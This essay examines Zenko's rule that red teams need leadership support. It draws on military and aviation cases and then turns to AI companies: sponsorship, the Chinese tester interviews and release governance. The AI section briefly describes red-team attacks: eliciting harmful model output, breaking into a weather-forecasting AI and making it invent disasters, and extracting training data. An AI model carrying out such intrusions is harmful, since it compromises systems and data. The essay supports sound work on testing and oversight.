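# "The Boss Must Buy In": Micah Zenko's First Rule for Red Teams and Its Use at AI Companies

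## What the rule says and why a red team needs a sponsor

A red team is a group that an institution asks to challenge its own plans, defences or assumptions, often by acting as its adversary. It may try to break into the institution's computers, command the enemy side in a war game, or argue that a strategy rests on a mistake. The name comes from the Cold War, when American planners used red, the colour of the Red Army, for the Soviet side. The people who defend the network or wrote the plan are the blue team. The practice developed in the armed forces and later spread to intelligence agencies, police departments and companies.

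Micah Zenko's *Red Team* (2015) was the first book to survey red teams across these fields. Zenko, then a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, spent five years on it. He drew on seventeen case studies and more than two hundred interviews with professional red teamers, according to the Council's *Think Like the Enemy, Urges Zenko in New Book on Red Teams* (2015). He also took the US Army's red-team course at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas.

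Zenko starts from the idea that you cannot grade your own homework. In the book excerpt that accompanies WBUR's *Succeeding By 'Thinking Like The Enemy'* (2015), he attributes the blindness of institutions to two kinds of bias. Cognitive biases make people poor judges of their own work. Organisational biases set in as employees absorb the culture around them and the preferences of their bosses, until they can no longer look critically at either. A red team can also come to share the outlook of the institution it is supposed to test, which Zenko calls institutional capture.

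### Three techniques and six practices

Zenko defines red teaming as a "structured process" for understanding the interests, intentions and capabilities of an institution or a competitor. Matthew Cancian (2017) points out in his review *Red Team* that this is broader than the usual definition, since most people in the field use the term only for seeing a problem through an adversary's eyes. Zenko's definition covers three techniques.

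A simulation rehearses an event before it happens. Before the New York marathon, the city's police commissioner gathers 40 or 50 commanders and officials and presents them with invented emergencies, such as a hundred runners fainting at mile 16. At one session, police who had guarded the race for years learned that its organisers keep alternative finish lines ready. A vulnerability probe is an attempt to break into a defended system. In 2015, US Homeland Security staff with no special training tried to carry banned weapons and explosives through airport checkpoints and succeeded 67 times out of 70. In alternative analysis, a team challenges the assumptions behind a plan or judgement. The CIA's Red Cell does this. George Tenet, then the agency's director, set it up two days after the 11 September 2001 attacks and kept terrorism specialists off it.

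From the interviews Zenko distilled six practices, which Fowler (2020), in *Book Review*, lists in the book's order:

1. *The boss must buy in*: the leader of the target institution has to back the team.
2. *Outside and objective, while inside and aware*: the team needs distance enough to judge the institution and knowledge enough to understand it.
3. *Fearless skeptics with finesse*: members think independently and can present what they find without alienating the people who must hear it.
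4. *Have a big bag of tricks*: the team adapts its methods to the case and stays unpredictable.
5. *Be willing to hear bad news and act on it*: the institution does something with the findings.
6. *Red team just enough, but no more*: constant challenge wears people down and stops the work.

Zenko does not offer these practices as laws. The chapter's epigraph, which he reprints in *Red Team Wisdom From Experts*, is from Gregory Fontenot, the retired colonel who ran the Leavenworth school. Fontenot advises anyone who hears "best practices" to run, because the *Titanic* had them too. But on a call with university students in early 2016, recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team* transcript, Zenko called the boss's support the most important practice of all.

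### How a team fails when the boss does not care

Zenko put the rule most briefly in The Parallax's *Why cybersecurity's future may be in the hands of the devil's advocate*, an interview from around the time of the book's release. He said that if the senior leader does not want the red team, its members will not get "the resources, the funding, the time, or the reach they need", and that the leader also has to make it known that the team matters.

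A red team needs a sponsor first of all to get funded, because red teaming is no company's core business. On the Council on Foreign Relations call, Zenko said that companies regard it as nice to have. They do it when a regulation requires it, as with payment cards and health records, when a disaster strikes someone in their sector, or when a senior person wants it. Price is seldom the obstacle, since a two-week test of a smaller company's network cost about $10,000 at the time. Outsiders can't easily get a red team started when an organization's leaders don't want one. In the WBUR excerpt, Zenko recounts that in the mid-2000s the national security adviser and the Senate intelligence committee asked for what amounted to an independent red-team review of the CIA's interrogation programme, but senior CIA officials never ordered one.

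A leader who has paid for a red team can still steer it away from whatever matters. The team and the client agree before a probe on what is fair game, and Zenko describes clients who forbid attacks during business hours, rule out any route through suppliers, and then allow attacks on only two network addresses between midnight and five in the morning. Real attackers ignore such limits. The thieves who stole customers' card data from the retailer Target got in through a heating and air-conditioning contractor, the kind of route these clients exclude. Other clients tip off their staff, so new intrusion monitors and warnings about fraudulent e-mail appear just before the test. In both cases, the client learns very little from the exercise.

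A red team can also lack time. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff has a small group of advisers who do some red teaming, but Zenko says the chairman's daily business takes up most of their time. Working closely with the boss did not help them, because the boss had not set aside time for red teaming.

A red team also needs a sponsor because staff won't cooperate with a team their boss ignores. In *Red Team*, the Council on Foreign Relations' transcript of a launch talk, Zenko quotes a Marine Corps red teamer who said his team, housed in a separate building, were like children at the kids' table. He also quotes a Marine lieutenant colonel who won each promotion by reading his boss's mind. Where promotion works that way, staff will notice a leader's indifference as quickly as an order, and they won't take the time to explain their plan to the red team. Zenko adds that employees who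 keep quiet do so mostly because they think speaking up is pointless, and only secondarily because they fear retaliation. A leader who commissions a review and leaves it unread reinforces that belief in everyone who knew about it. He therefore advises leaders not to ask for a red team unless they want to hear from it.

The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), written for the Pentagon by a panel of outside advisers, contains an earlier version of the rule. It lists "top cover", meaning support that sometimes has to come from the very top, among the ingredients of success, but ranks an institutional culture that values internal criticism first. The two may be closer than they look, because leaders shape culture. One of Zenko's favourite examples is General Motors, whose faulty ignition switches killed well over a hundred people. Nobody there told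 engineers to disregard safety, but the board and senior managers kept stressing quarterly profits, and it became part of the culture for engineers to describe defects in mild language.

### Sponsorship, protection and willingness to act

"Buy-in" covers several things that a leader can give separately. According to James King's review *Red Team* (2016), the boss must support the team, be willing to hear its criticism, and make it safe for members to contradict the boss's own policies. It helps to treat these as sponsorship, protection and willingness to act.

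Sponsorship means that a senior leader commissions the team and uses their power to get it a budget, access and a hearing for its findings. It isn't always obvious who that leader is. For a network test, it may be the chief security officer. When a questioner at the launch talk asked who was at the top in military procurement, Zenko suggested that Congress demand the review and allow about $5 million and a year for it.

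Protection means that members are not punished for what they report. Zenko told the same audience that in most institutions "mavericks get hunted down and killed" unless a senior sponsor protects them. His examples of excellent red teamers suggest how scarce this protection is. One is the "terminal colonel", who knows everything about the institution and will never make general. Another is an American undergraduate who spent a summer with the British defence ministry's red team and told senior officials what nobody else would. Both could speak freely because the boss had little to give them or take away. Blue-team staff need protection too. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team* transcript of a second launch talk, Zenko describes an intruder who walks through offices in a shirt announcing that he is the company's IT guy. Zenko argues that the firm should not fire the employees who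 let him pass, because the fault lies in the security culture.

Having a sponsor also creates a risk. The Defense Science Board listed, among the typical causes of failure, a red team that loses its independence by trying to work out what its sponsor really wants. That temptation grows the more a team owes to one leader, and Zenko's second practice, on distance, has to counter this effect of his first.

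Zenko separates willingness to act from the rest of buy-in and makes it its own practice, the fifth. This makes sense because the two come at different times. A leader promises support before anyone knows what the team will find, when the promise is easy to make. Acting comes afterwards, when the findings may mean delay, expense or embarrassment. Many leaders never get past the promise. Zenko describes executives who read the results of a break-in, agree that they are troubling, put them on a table and do nothing. The US aviation authority's red team had the same experience before September 2001. Yet a leader who is ready to act but has never secured the team's access will have nothing worth acting on. Shelving a report also makes it harder for the next team to get honest answers from staff, whatever the boss says at the outset.

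A leader can act on a finding without accepting it. Zenko repeats that red teams are "never determinative", and the Defense Science Board likewise asked for serious consideration but added that this did not imply acceptance. Jason Begley (2016), in his review *Red Team*, reports that the book's list of worst practices includes adopting a red team's findings as policy and letting the team make the decision. So a leader who studies a warning and rejects it for good reasons has followed the rule, though it can be very hard for outsiders to distinguish that leader from one who never took the warning seriously.

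This makes the rule hard to test. Adam Segal, in *Book Review*, notes that there is no accepted measure of what red teams achieve. Without one, people may conclude that the boss never really bought in simply because the team failed. The people Zenko interviewed also had a stake in the answer. He conceded at the first launch talk that consultants tell only stories of success and always blame the client when an engagement fails. He also interviewed recipients of red teams' work, including former CIA directors, and the account of how teams lose support is plausible in its details, but it still comes largely from red teamers.

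### Why leaders hold back

In *Five Red Team Insights for Leaders and Practitioners*, published six months after the book, Zenko tried to explain why support is so rare. Every senior leader he met praised critical thinking in the abstract, but few did anything to cultivate it. They sincerely believed that they already knew what was going on in their organisations, or that somebody would warn them of anything serious in time. But Zenko argues that employees who have learned not to raise small problems will not suddenly raise large ones. General Martin Dempsey, later chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recalled that when he received his fourth star, another general whispered to him that nobody would ever tell him the truth again.

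Leaders also let a team examine workflow or daily tasks but balk when it questions the underlying vision and assumptions. They prefer studying rivals to studying their own organizations. Many large corporations employ people to gather intelligence on competitors but nobody to question the company's own strategy. Military commands have many analysts who think like the enemy but at most a handful who look for flaws in the commander's plan.

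Zenko says that these findings apply primarily to alternative analysis and are less useful for physical or computer break-ins. This makes sense because an intruder can show the chief executive a video of the break-in, whereas someone who doubts a strategy has only an argument. But the distinction isn't sharp, since Zenko also describes clients who dismiss successful break-ins on the ground that the attackers were too good. Red teamers responded by using crude, commercially available tools so that clients couldn't make that excuse.

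Under the rule, a boss must have the humility to support a red team before it starts work, but the boss's lack of humility is what makes the team necessary. Zenko's interviewees thought it usually took a crisis to win that support. Dan Erwin, a security officer at Dow Chemical, said that the best way to interest management in a disaster plan was to burn down the building across the street.

By 2025 Zenko was using "buy-in" differently. He had become a partner at McChrystal Group, a consultancy that sells red teaming among other services, and in *Five Things Every Leader Should Know About Red Teaming* (Zenko, 2025) he presents buy-in as a result of the exercise. He argues that when a large group from all levels helps test a strategy, its members see their views reflected in the decision and carry it out with more conviction. This is staff buy-in to the strategy, whereas the 2015 rule concerned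 the leader's attitude to the red team, which staff enthusiasm cannot replace. Broad participation also suits only some red-team work, since a simulated break-in tests very little if everyone knows about it beforehand.

### Whether the team has to be separate

Cancian, a former Marine captain, has a more basic objection, which is that Zenko says too little about why an institution needs a special cell of critics when it could try to make everyone a critical thinker. Zenko answers that an institution runs on settled guidance, practices and culture, and that nothing would get done if its people questioned every process each morning. Cancian accepts this but thinks the answer is so brief that it leaves Zenko open to criticism from those who would rather build a critical culture.

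This answer supports the first rule more than Zenko makes explicit. If routine keeps an institution working, a group whose job is to question routine has no natural place in it. The ordinary budget won't cover the group and managers in the ordinary chain of command have no use for it, so someone with authority over both has to keep it there. Zenko gave another reason for keeping a red team separate when a State Department official asked whether a diverse workforce would do as well. He replied that people who work together every day come to think alike, however different they were at the start.

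In *Friendly Fire*, Frank Hoffman (2015), who worked with the Marine Corps for nearly thirty years, agrees with Zenko about support from the top but worries about how a special cadre affects other officers. The Corps was training roughly 20 red teamers while about 400 future commanders and planners passed through its schools each year, and those officers might conclude that hard thinking was someone else's job. Britain's defence ministry has since taken a broader approach too. Its announcement, *New Red Teaming Handbook published* (2021), describes a third edition that addresses anyone who has to solve problems or make decisions, and leaves formal red teams to the second part. Whether an organization trains a few red teamers or everyone, it still needs the boss's support, because a commander who resents criticism from one appointed critic is unlikely to welcome it from many officers.

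## Military and government cases that test the rule

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge 2002 was the largest and most expensive trial of new fighting concepts that the US military had ever run. The general in charge chose the red team's leader himself, promised him a fair contest, then set the result aside when the red team won. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) reconstructs the episode from interviews with most of the senior officials involved and from the military's own report.

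Congress had ordered the exercise, which took two years to prepare and cost $250 million. It involved 13,500 service members at 17 simulation sites and nine live training sites. US Joint Forces Command, a three-year-old headquarters, ran it to test ideas that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld favoured, above all that better sensors and networks would let American commanders see the whole battlefield and win quickly. A blue team of 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell played the United States in a scenario set in 2007. A red team of 90 played an unnamed enemy that participants widely took to be Iraq or Iran. A control group, called the white cell, refereed.

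General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, gave the red team to Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general whom he considered a "devious sort of guy". Van Riper had reason to be wary. In the command's game the year before, the referees told him that the United States had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although the blue commander had never located them. The command then told Congress that the game had confirmed its theories. When Van Riper objected, he was promised that the next exercise would be honest and allow free play, and on the eve of Millennium Challenge, Kernan said that the red side could win.

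The blue team opened with an eight-point ultimatum, the last point of which demanded surrender. Van Riper expected an attack to follow, so he struck first, as soon as the American carrier group came within range. His forces fired missiles from land, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, and sent in speedboats packed with explosives. They sank 19 ships, including the carrier, in five or perhaps ten minutes by Van Riper's estimate.

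Kernan ordered the white cell to refloat the ships. Live troops, including paratroopers of the 82nd Airborne Division, had left their normal training for a single 36-hour window to force their way ashore, and they needed a fleet to do it. The white cell then forbade the red team to shoot at the blue team's transport aircraft, made it place its air defences in the open where the blue team could destroy them, and barred it from using its chemical weapons. Van Riper's chief of staff was getting conflicting orders. When Van Riper complained, Kernan answered that a real enemy would never have acted as he had. Six days into the exercise, Van Riper gave up command and stayed on as an adviser for the remaining 17 days, during which the blue team achieved most of its aims.

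He handed six copies of a critical report to senior leaders of the command and never heard back. After one of his e-mails leaked to the *Army Times*, officials insisted that the exercise had validated all 11 of its major concepts, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs denied that anyone had rigged it. Yet the command conceded in its own 752-page report that the red team's freedom had been "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted", which guaranteed a blue victory. According to the National Security Archive (2024), a research group in Washington, the Pentagon took eleven years to answer one of the group's requests for an after-action report, and then released only part of it.

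Kernan's support was real but limited. He deliberately picked a difficult opponent, gave him staff and publicly promised him freedom, and he withdrew that freedom only when the red team's success threatened the rest of the programme. Van Riper's account is roughly that the boss cheated, which Zenko thinks is misleading. Congress had made demands, the lines of authority were unclear, and the live troops had a fixed schedule. Van Riper also arrived believing that the concepts were dangerous and that commanders would soon use some of them in Iraq, so he set out to win outright in order to expose them. Restarting the game after an early defeat was sensible when thousands of people were waiting to take part. The later restrictions and the claim that the concepts had passed are harder to excuse.

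The red team did change one senior officer's mind. Bell admitted that it had "sunk my damn navy" and called the exercise a "eureka" moment. He soon received his fourth star, and he estimates that he went on to set up at least 20 red teams in Europe and Korea. The finding had this effect even though the sponsor discounted it, because Bell was willing to learn from a result that embarrassed him. His case is an exception to a strict reading of Zenko's rule, in which a red team without the boss's support is wasted.

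### The aviation red team

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which then oversaw U.S. airport security, created its red team in 1990. The agency's head had promised Congress and a presidential commission better security after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003), which receives whistleblower disclosures, describes the team as four to eight agents who tried to smuggle weapons and mock bombs past airport screeners. The red team hid its mock bombs among other items, while the FAA's local offices, which also ran tests, had to put theirs in uncluttered bags where the X-ray operator could readily see them.

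Bogdan Dzakovic, a leader of the FAA's red team, told the 9/11 Commission that his team had breached security up to 90 per cent of the time (*Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic*, 2003). In 1996 the team sent 31 simulated bombs through the baggage system at a large European airport, and screeners missed every one. In 1998 it found that screeners caught about 10 per cent of test objects at airports where a local office had reported 90 per cent. Dzakovic testified that managers ordered agents to leave some findings out of their reports, to stay away from airports that had done especially badly and, from August 1999, to warn local offices of upcoming tests. He sent a memo up the chain to the FAA's administrator in 1998 and got no acknowledgement.

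The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2002) investigated and confirmed that the red team had reported high failure rates throughout its existence and that many of the weaknesses remained after the attacks. But it found no evidence of deliberate suppression. The red team's manager said he had introduced the warnings because agents kept arriving to find the scanners out of service, and the failure rate rose slightly afterwards. Dzakovic remembers two airports that scored 100 per cent after a warning. The average failure rate cannot show whether warnings improved results, since agents followed the instruction to give them unevenly.

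In Frankfurt, the European case, officials had trained the screeners and used the results to argue for better scanners, but they never told the red team. This helps explain why Dzakovic believed there had been a cover-up, while the inspector general found disorder. Dzakovic rejects the inspector general's account and says the investigators ignored witnesses and documents that supported him. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel accepted that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the red team and endangered the public, but it also accepted the finding that there had been no deliberate suppression. Zenko's statement that Dzakovic won his case is therefore a little too simple.

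The inspector general's letter shows how a warning could reach headquarters and go no further. Headquarters sent letters of correction to airlines but usually did not copy them to the local offices responsible for checking that the airlines had made changes. Nobody at headquarters tracked repairs. The FAA also held that it could not base enforcement cases on the red team's findings, because the team's tests went beyond the standard set for the airlines. Zenko told a Council on Foreign Relations audience that when the agency did impose fines, arbitration cut them to almost nothing. In this case "willingness to act" meant redesigning a procedure, which takes longer and earns less credit than agreeing with a report. A sympathetic administrator who changed none of this would have got much the same result.

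Officials also failed to protect the red team. After the attacks the team stopped operating, and Dzakovic testified that he spent most of 2002 punching holes in paper and assembling binders for new employees of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which took over airport security. In answer to the Special Counsel's question about accountability, Admiral James Loy, who ran the TSA, assured her that no former member of the red team would conduct covert tests again. She pointed out that the inspector general had faulted the managers above the team and found no wrongdoing by its members.

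### Afghanistan and the CIA

The evidence about General Stanley McChrystal, who took command of American and NATO forces in Afghanistan in 2009, is much thinner. Zenko's book tells of a bad experience between the general and a red team called an "effects cell". King takes the story as a caution about commanders' support, and does not think Zenko meant that McChrystal should have adopted the team's assessment. Common Dreams (2010), an American news site, reported that McChrystal's staff was also supposed to create a red team of outside specialists. A single unnamed source said that the idea died after the general's inner circle tightened its control over outside information. The site's sources added that David Kilcullen, a counterinsurgency specialist, lost a planned post as adviser after his criticism of targeted killings clashed with that circle's assumptions. If so, dissent carried a price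 at that headquarters, but Kilcullen was not a red teamer and the sourcing is weak. (Zenko later joined the consultancy that McChrystal founded.)

At the CIA, by contrast, the support came from the director, George Tenet, who wanted the Red Cell to "piss off" senior officials. The freedoms it received have long outlasted his tenure. On the Council on Foreign Relations call, Zenko explained that the Red Cell chooses its own subjects and does not have to clear its papers with the rest of the agency. Ordinary intelligence reports go through coordination, in which every office can remove whatever it dislikes, while a Red Cell paper needs approval from only one person, who almost never rejects it. The 12 or 13 analysts serve for about two years and then return to their old jobs. In Zenko's time, they produced 50 or 60 papers a year.

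Its readers included a defence secretary and a national security adviser, who told Zenko that they read everything it sent them. Richard Haass, who headed the State Department's policy planning staff after the September 11 attacks, also read the papers every day. But at the Council on Foreign Relations launch he questioned how much influence they had, since officials can easily dismiss a group whose known job is to be contrary. He recalled the papers as "almost like a little bit of a break" from other intelligence. The praise Zenko collected mostly shows that officials read the papers, which is a weaker achievement than getting officials to act on them.

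| Case | Sponsorship | Protection | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium Challenge 2002 | Strong until the red team won | Van Riper was retired and had little to lose; Bell won promotion | The command claimed success; Bell set up red teams of his own |
| FAA red team | A mandate and staff, little attention from the top | Poor: Dzakovic lost his role | Letters and some fines, no tracking, no lasting improvement |
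| McChrystal's headquarters | Weak, on thin evidence | Doubtful | Unknown |
| CIA Red Cell | Strong, and it outlasted Tenet | Good: free choice of subject, one signature | Wide readership; effect on decisions unclear |

Tenet wanted the Red Cell himself, whereas Congress ordered Millennium Challenge and the FAA built its team to keep promises it had made under pressure after a bombing. This fits Zenko's view that a leader has to want the team, but the Red Cell also had the easier task. Officials could enjoy one of its papers and change nothing, while acting on the other teams' findings would have required the FAA to confront the airlines and Joint Forces Command to give up ideas the defence secretary was promoting. With so few cases, it is impossible to separate the effect of the sponsor's attitude from the effect of how hard it was to act on the team's findings.

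### Hindsight

People remember the FAA team because of the September 2001 attacks. Other agencies may well have ignored similar warnings without any disaster, but people rarely write about those cases. Selection also works in the opposite direction. There are very few cases of complete indifference to study because a team that no leader wants usually never forms, as may have happened in Afghanistan.

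Some of the evidence holds up against this objection because it doesn't depend on the outcome. Nobody at the FAA tracked repairs, and that would have been just as serious a fault if the attacks had never happened. But better tracking might not have made much difference, and Zenko concedes that acting on the warnings might not have prevented the attacks. The TSA later built a system to follow up recommendations and a database to monitor trends, and gave screeners immediate feedback. Even Dzakovic, who disliked much else about its programme, granted that it was doing well at passing results on. Yet screeners missed nearly everything in the undercover tests of 2015. Those tests are not comparable with the ones from the 1990s, but they suggest that a leader can do much of what the rule requires without solving the problem.

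### Reading buy-in back from the result

In July 2002, Kernan's words, his budget and his choice of Van Riper all suggested strong support. That support looks weak only because of what he did after losing. If "the boss never really bought in" just means that the boss ignored the findings, the rule is true by definition and can't be used to predict anything.

The way out is to look for signs of support that an observer can check before the red team reports. These cases suggest several:

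- **How the leader treated earlier critics.** Anderson and Dilegge (2015), in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, write that independent analysts had advised Joint Forces Command to scrap the concepts after smaller trials, and that the command got rid of the analysts. Anderson served on the 2002 red team, so he is not a neutral witness.
- **Who can change the rules during the test.** The white cell had authority to intervene, and it took orders from Kernan, whose command was promoting the concepts.
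- **Whether the schedule leaves room for a bad result.** The 36-hour window did not. Zenko now advises leaders to test a decision as soon as there is a concept to evaluate, before anyone has fixed the plan.
- **Who has to respond to each finding, and by when.** The FAA team's founding document from 1994 did not assign responsibility for follow-up.
- **Whether the team learns what happened to its findings.** The inspector general recommended that the TSA guarantee this.
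- **Whether findings reach the leader unedited**, as the Red Cell's do.

Millennium Challenge fails the first three items on the list before the simulated fighting starts, and the FAA team fails the next two. The list was drawn from these failures, so it is bound to fit them. A fair test would score a new set of red teams on the day they start work and then check which institutions acted on their findings.

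Some practitioners already make this kind of judgement. Zenko told one Council on Foreign Relations audience that the British defence ministry's red team turns away clients who won't act on its work. He told another about a US government agency that asked him how to red-team its work on Syria. After hearing his conditions for success, its staff recognised that their leadership would not tolerate the challenge and dropped the idea. They may have been too pessimistic, but they made the judgement before there were any results to go by.

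Leaders can fake each of these signs to some degree. The FAA team had a charter, the backing of a presidential commission, and members with prestige within the security division. A leader can make a speech in favour of dissent without giving anything up, so the more useful signs are those that require the leader to give something up, such as a deadline that somebody else enforces or a referee whom the leader cannot overrule.

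### Capture by the sponsor

The Defense Science Board's worry about teams losing their independence applies even to the CIA's Red Cell, which began to lose its own by helping other offices. They asked it to support their analysis, and it spent time filling gaps in routine work instead of pursuing its own subjects. A former head of the unit told Zenko that it would do less of this under a later reorganisation. In Millennium Challenge, the referee answered to the sponsor. Van Riper told his team to follow the orders it was getting, then gave up command.

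This objection seriously weakens the slogan, since "the boss must buy in" could easily be taken to mean that the boss should stay closely involved. It applies less to a version in which the sponsor supplies money, access and a hearing, while someone else controls the questions, the rules and the wording of the findings. The Red Cell roughly follows this design, and so does the British team, which chooses what it works on and needs nobody's approval for its reports. It also helps if the sponsor does not own the plan being tested. Kernan had called Millennium Challenge "the key to military transformation" before it began, so a red victory reflected partly on him.

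### Good reasons to say no

Leaders also reject findings because the findings are wrong, or because the drawbacks of acting on them outweigh the benefits, so a refusal does not always show a lack of buy-in. Kernan had a defensible case: he had troops waiting at Fort Bragg and off San Diego, a mandate from Congress, and an opponent who said he wanted to discredit the project. The FAA also had an argument, since it is unfair to fine a company for failing a test that goes beyond the published standard.

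An observer can tell a considered refusal from a brush-off without knowing who was right. A leader who has weighed a finding can give the team reasons and let it respond, and won't then announce that the plan passed. The FAA's fairness objection ruled out fines under the existing standard, but it didn't justify leaving the standard unchanged or repairs untracked. Kernan could have told Van Riper that the fleet had to return for the landing, recorded the first battle as a red victory, and reported both to Congress. Instead, senior officials told the press that every major concept had passed, and Van Riper never got an answer to his report.

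## Who sponsors red teams at AI companies and who decides on their findings

At Millennium Challenge, General Kernan chose the red team's leader, held the budget and commanded the referees. At an AI company, several people usually share those powers. The red team deliberately tries to make an AI system behave harmfully or fail so that the company can fix the fault, but the manager who asks for the test often can't delay the product.

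A red team at an AI company may depend on several bosses, and full support from one doesn't guarantee support from the others. A tester's boss may be the product manager, who decides what to attack and how many days remain before launch. A security chief can authorise a mock break-in and give the team access to internal systems. The chief executive usually decides how much computing power goes to testing rather than to the next model, and whether to release a model. The board can overrule the chief executive but depends on others to tell it what the tests found. When an outside firm does the testing, its manager also has influence over the work and an interest in keeping the AI company as a client.

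### Testing the model and testing the strategy

Which boss must buy in also depends on what the team tests. Janssen (2026), in *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, matches each kind of test to a level of the organisation. Technical safety teams handle attempts to draw harmful output from a model, and the security chief handles attacks on the network. A risk or board committee is the natural sponsor for tests of whether oversight works under pressure. A test of the assumptions behind the strategy needs sponsorship from the board or the top executives, who probably approved that strategy themselves.

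*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticizes AI companies for adopting mostly the technical part of red teaming. The companies test systems they have already built, whereas red teaming began as a way to challenge a plan before anyone approved it. The paper proposes that a team ask at the outset whether the problem needs AI at all, what motives drive the project and how an adversary might exploit the result.

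A company that builds the most capable models relies on larger assumptions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) rests partly on the view that if one developer paused for safety while others pressed on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. That may well be right, but it is also a convenient belief for a company that wants to keep building, so it deserves a challenge from someone with no stake in it. Testing whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon cannot show whether the belief is true.

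Almost all the available evidence is about tests of models and products. There is little evidence on whether leaders at AI companies resist tests of their own ideas, as Zenko found leaders doing elsewhere.

### What testers in China told researchers

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) gives a detailed inside account of AI red teaming, based on interviews with 17 people in China who test generative AI systems or work closely with testers. The researchers used the first two interviews to refine their questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. Most participants worked at technology companies or for outside testing firms, and five were university researchers.

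Eleven described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described it starting just before public release. By then, a serious finding means reopening work that the company has already paid for. One tester from an outside firm recalled that his boss implied at the start of an exercise that they should not be too harsh, and on the fifth day hinted that they should "let the blue team win" to avoid trouble later.

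Another outside tester's team got into a weather-forecasting system through a back door and paused the sensors that fed it. The team also made the system produce invented weather disasters, which managers liked at first because they might draw traffic on social media. Then the attacks exposed a flaw in the system's architecture that the defenders could not fix. Like Kernan, the managers had supported the red team until its success threatened the project. They were furious and ordered the team to stop.

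It isn't clear in either story which boss was at fault. A contractor's manager who asks for a gentle test may be protecting the contract, regardless of what the developer's leaders wanted to hear. In the weather case, the client was the one who got angry.

A third participant, who worked on a shopping platform's internal red team, said her company put shareholders first because violations were common in the industry and regulators were unlikely to single out one company. She said it would avoid being the least compliant company on safety but aim to be the second least. She thought the safest company would have to sacrifice customer experience.

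The interviews also show how little some sponsors provide. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced a blue team of 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Ren and colleagues argue that companies trying to catch up with the market leaders put their limited computing power into better models and leave little for safety tests. A manager at such a company could want a thorough test but be unable to give the team the computing power to run it.

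In a more positive account, a participant who worked on a therapy chatbot said his team arranged for a human counsellor to see testers who showed signs of distress, and regarded this as a duty.

Ren and colleagues recommend "leadership buy-in" as a remedy for minimal compliance, reaching Zenko's rule by a different route. But they did not compare companies with committed and uncommitted leaders, so their interviews can't show that more commitment would have led to better tests.

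The sample is also small, more than half of the participants had been red teaming for less than a year, and the researchers recruited them through social networks and personal referrals. If the two counts on timing don't overlap, they cover everyone in the main study, including university researchers who may have had no product to launch. The study doesn't include explanations from the managers who gave the hints and orders. Seventeen interviews can't establish how common such orders are in China, and they are even weaker evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic. They do show that some bosses interfere in AI red teaming much as Zenko described in other fields.

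### Proposed remedies

Starting earlier would address the problem of sunk costs. Ren and colleagues want red teaming throughout development, when a design is still open to change and criticism is less disruptive. This requires more from the sponsor, who has to fund a team for months before there is a finished product to test.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI red teams adopt a practice from network security, in which the host organisation and the red team agree on rules of engagement before a test. These rules set out the scope, the kind of attacker to imitate and what happens to the findings. The red team would promise to stay within those bounds and report responsibly. In return, the host would give good-faith testers legal protection, let them publish after a grace period and work with them on repairs. In a comparison of the research literature,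 none of 99 papers on AI red teams described such a preparatory stage.

Such an agreement would make it harder for a manager to call off a test once its results became unwelcome. It would do less to stop a manager from writing rules that exclude everything important, as some of Zenko's clients did.

A second remedy is a system for following up on findings, which the Federal Aviation Administration lacked. Majumdar and colleagues want companies to track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix has not caused a new problem. They argue that without these steps, red teaming is merely "performative".

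This kind of follow-up is harder with AI because many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues point out that researchers have spent more than a decade studying images altered to fool image classifiers, with little progress on making the classifiers robust. A company that tracked such findings would accumulate items that nobody could close. The boss then has to decide whether to add other safeguards around the model, restrict it, delay it or accept the risk. A useful tracking system would record who made that choice and why.

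When one company fixes a flaw, other companies may still have it. Researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract a model's training data, and OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Better coordination between companies might have prevented this.

Janssen's design for testing strategy goes furthest. In it, a board's audit committee, or another independent committee, commissions the work and records the scope in the minutes, so that the executive who owns the strategy cannot narrow that scope. Management may correct factual errors but may not delete, soften or rewrite findings. The team has no role in carrying out the strategy and no continuing financial interest in it, and presents its report directly to the committee. If management refuses access to a document, the team reports the refusal as a finding. The board then records whether it approves the strategy,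 attaches conditions, defers it, sends it back for redesign or rejects it.

Under these rules, Kernan could not have sponsored the test of his own programme. Janssen acknowledges that the design is an untested proposal. It is meant for organisations that adopt AI rather than those that build it, and it assumes that the board has some independence from the strategy. At a company founded to build ever more capable models, the directors may be as committed to that plan as the chief executive.

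### Who can stop a release

AI companies have published safety frameworks that set out which test results require which safeguards, and who decides. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards. The group can advise approving a release, running more tests or strengthening protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

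The committee can require safeguards and even halt a release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that it had twice formally requested a delay and had many other times asked for more information before its final review. This is some of the best public evidence that a board at an AI company uses its power over releases, although two requests for delay can't show whether the committee would hold out against a determined chief executive.

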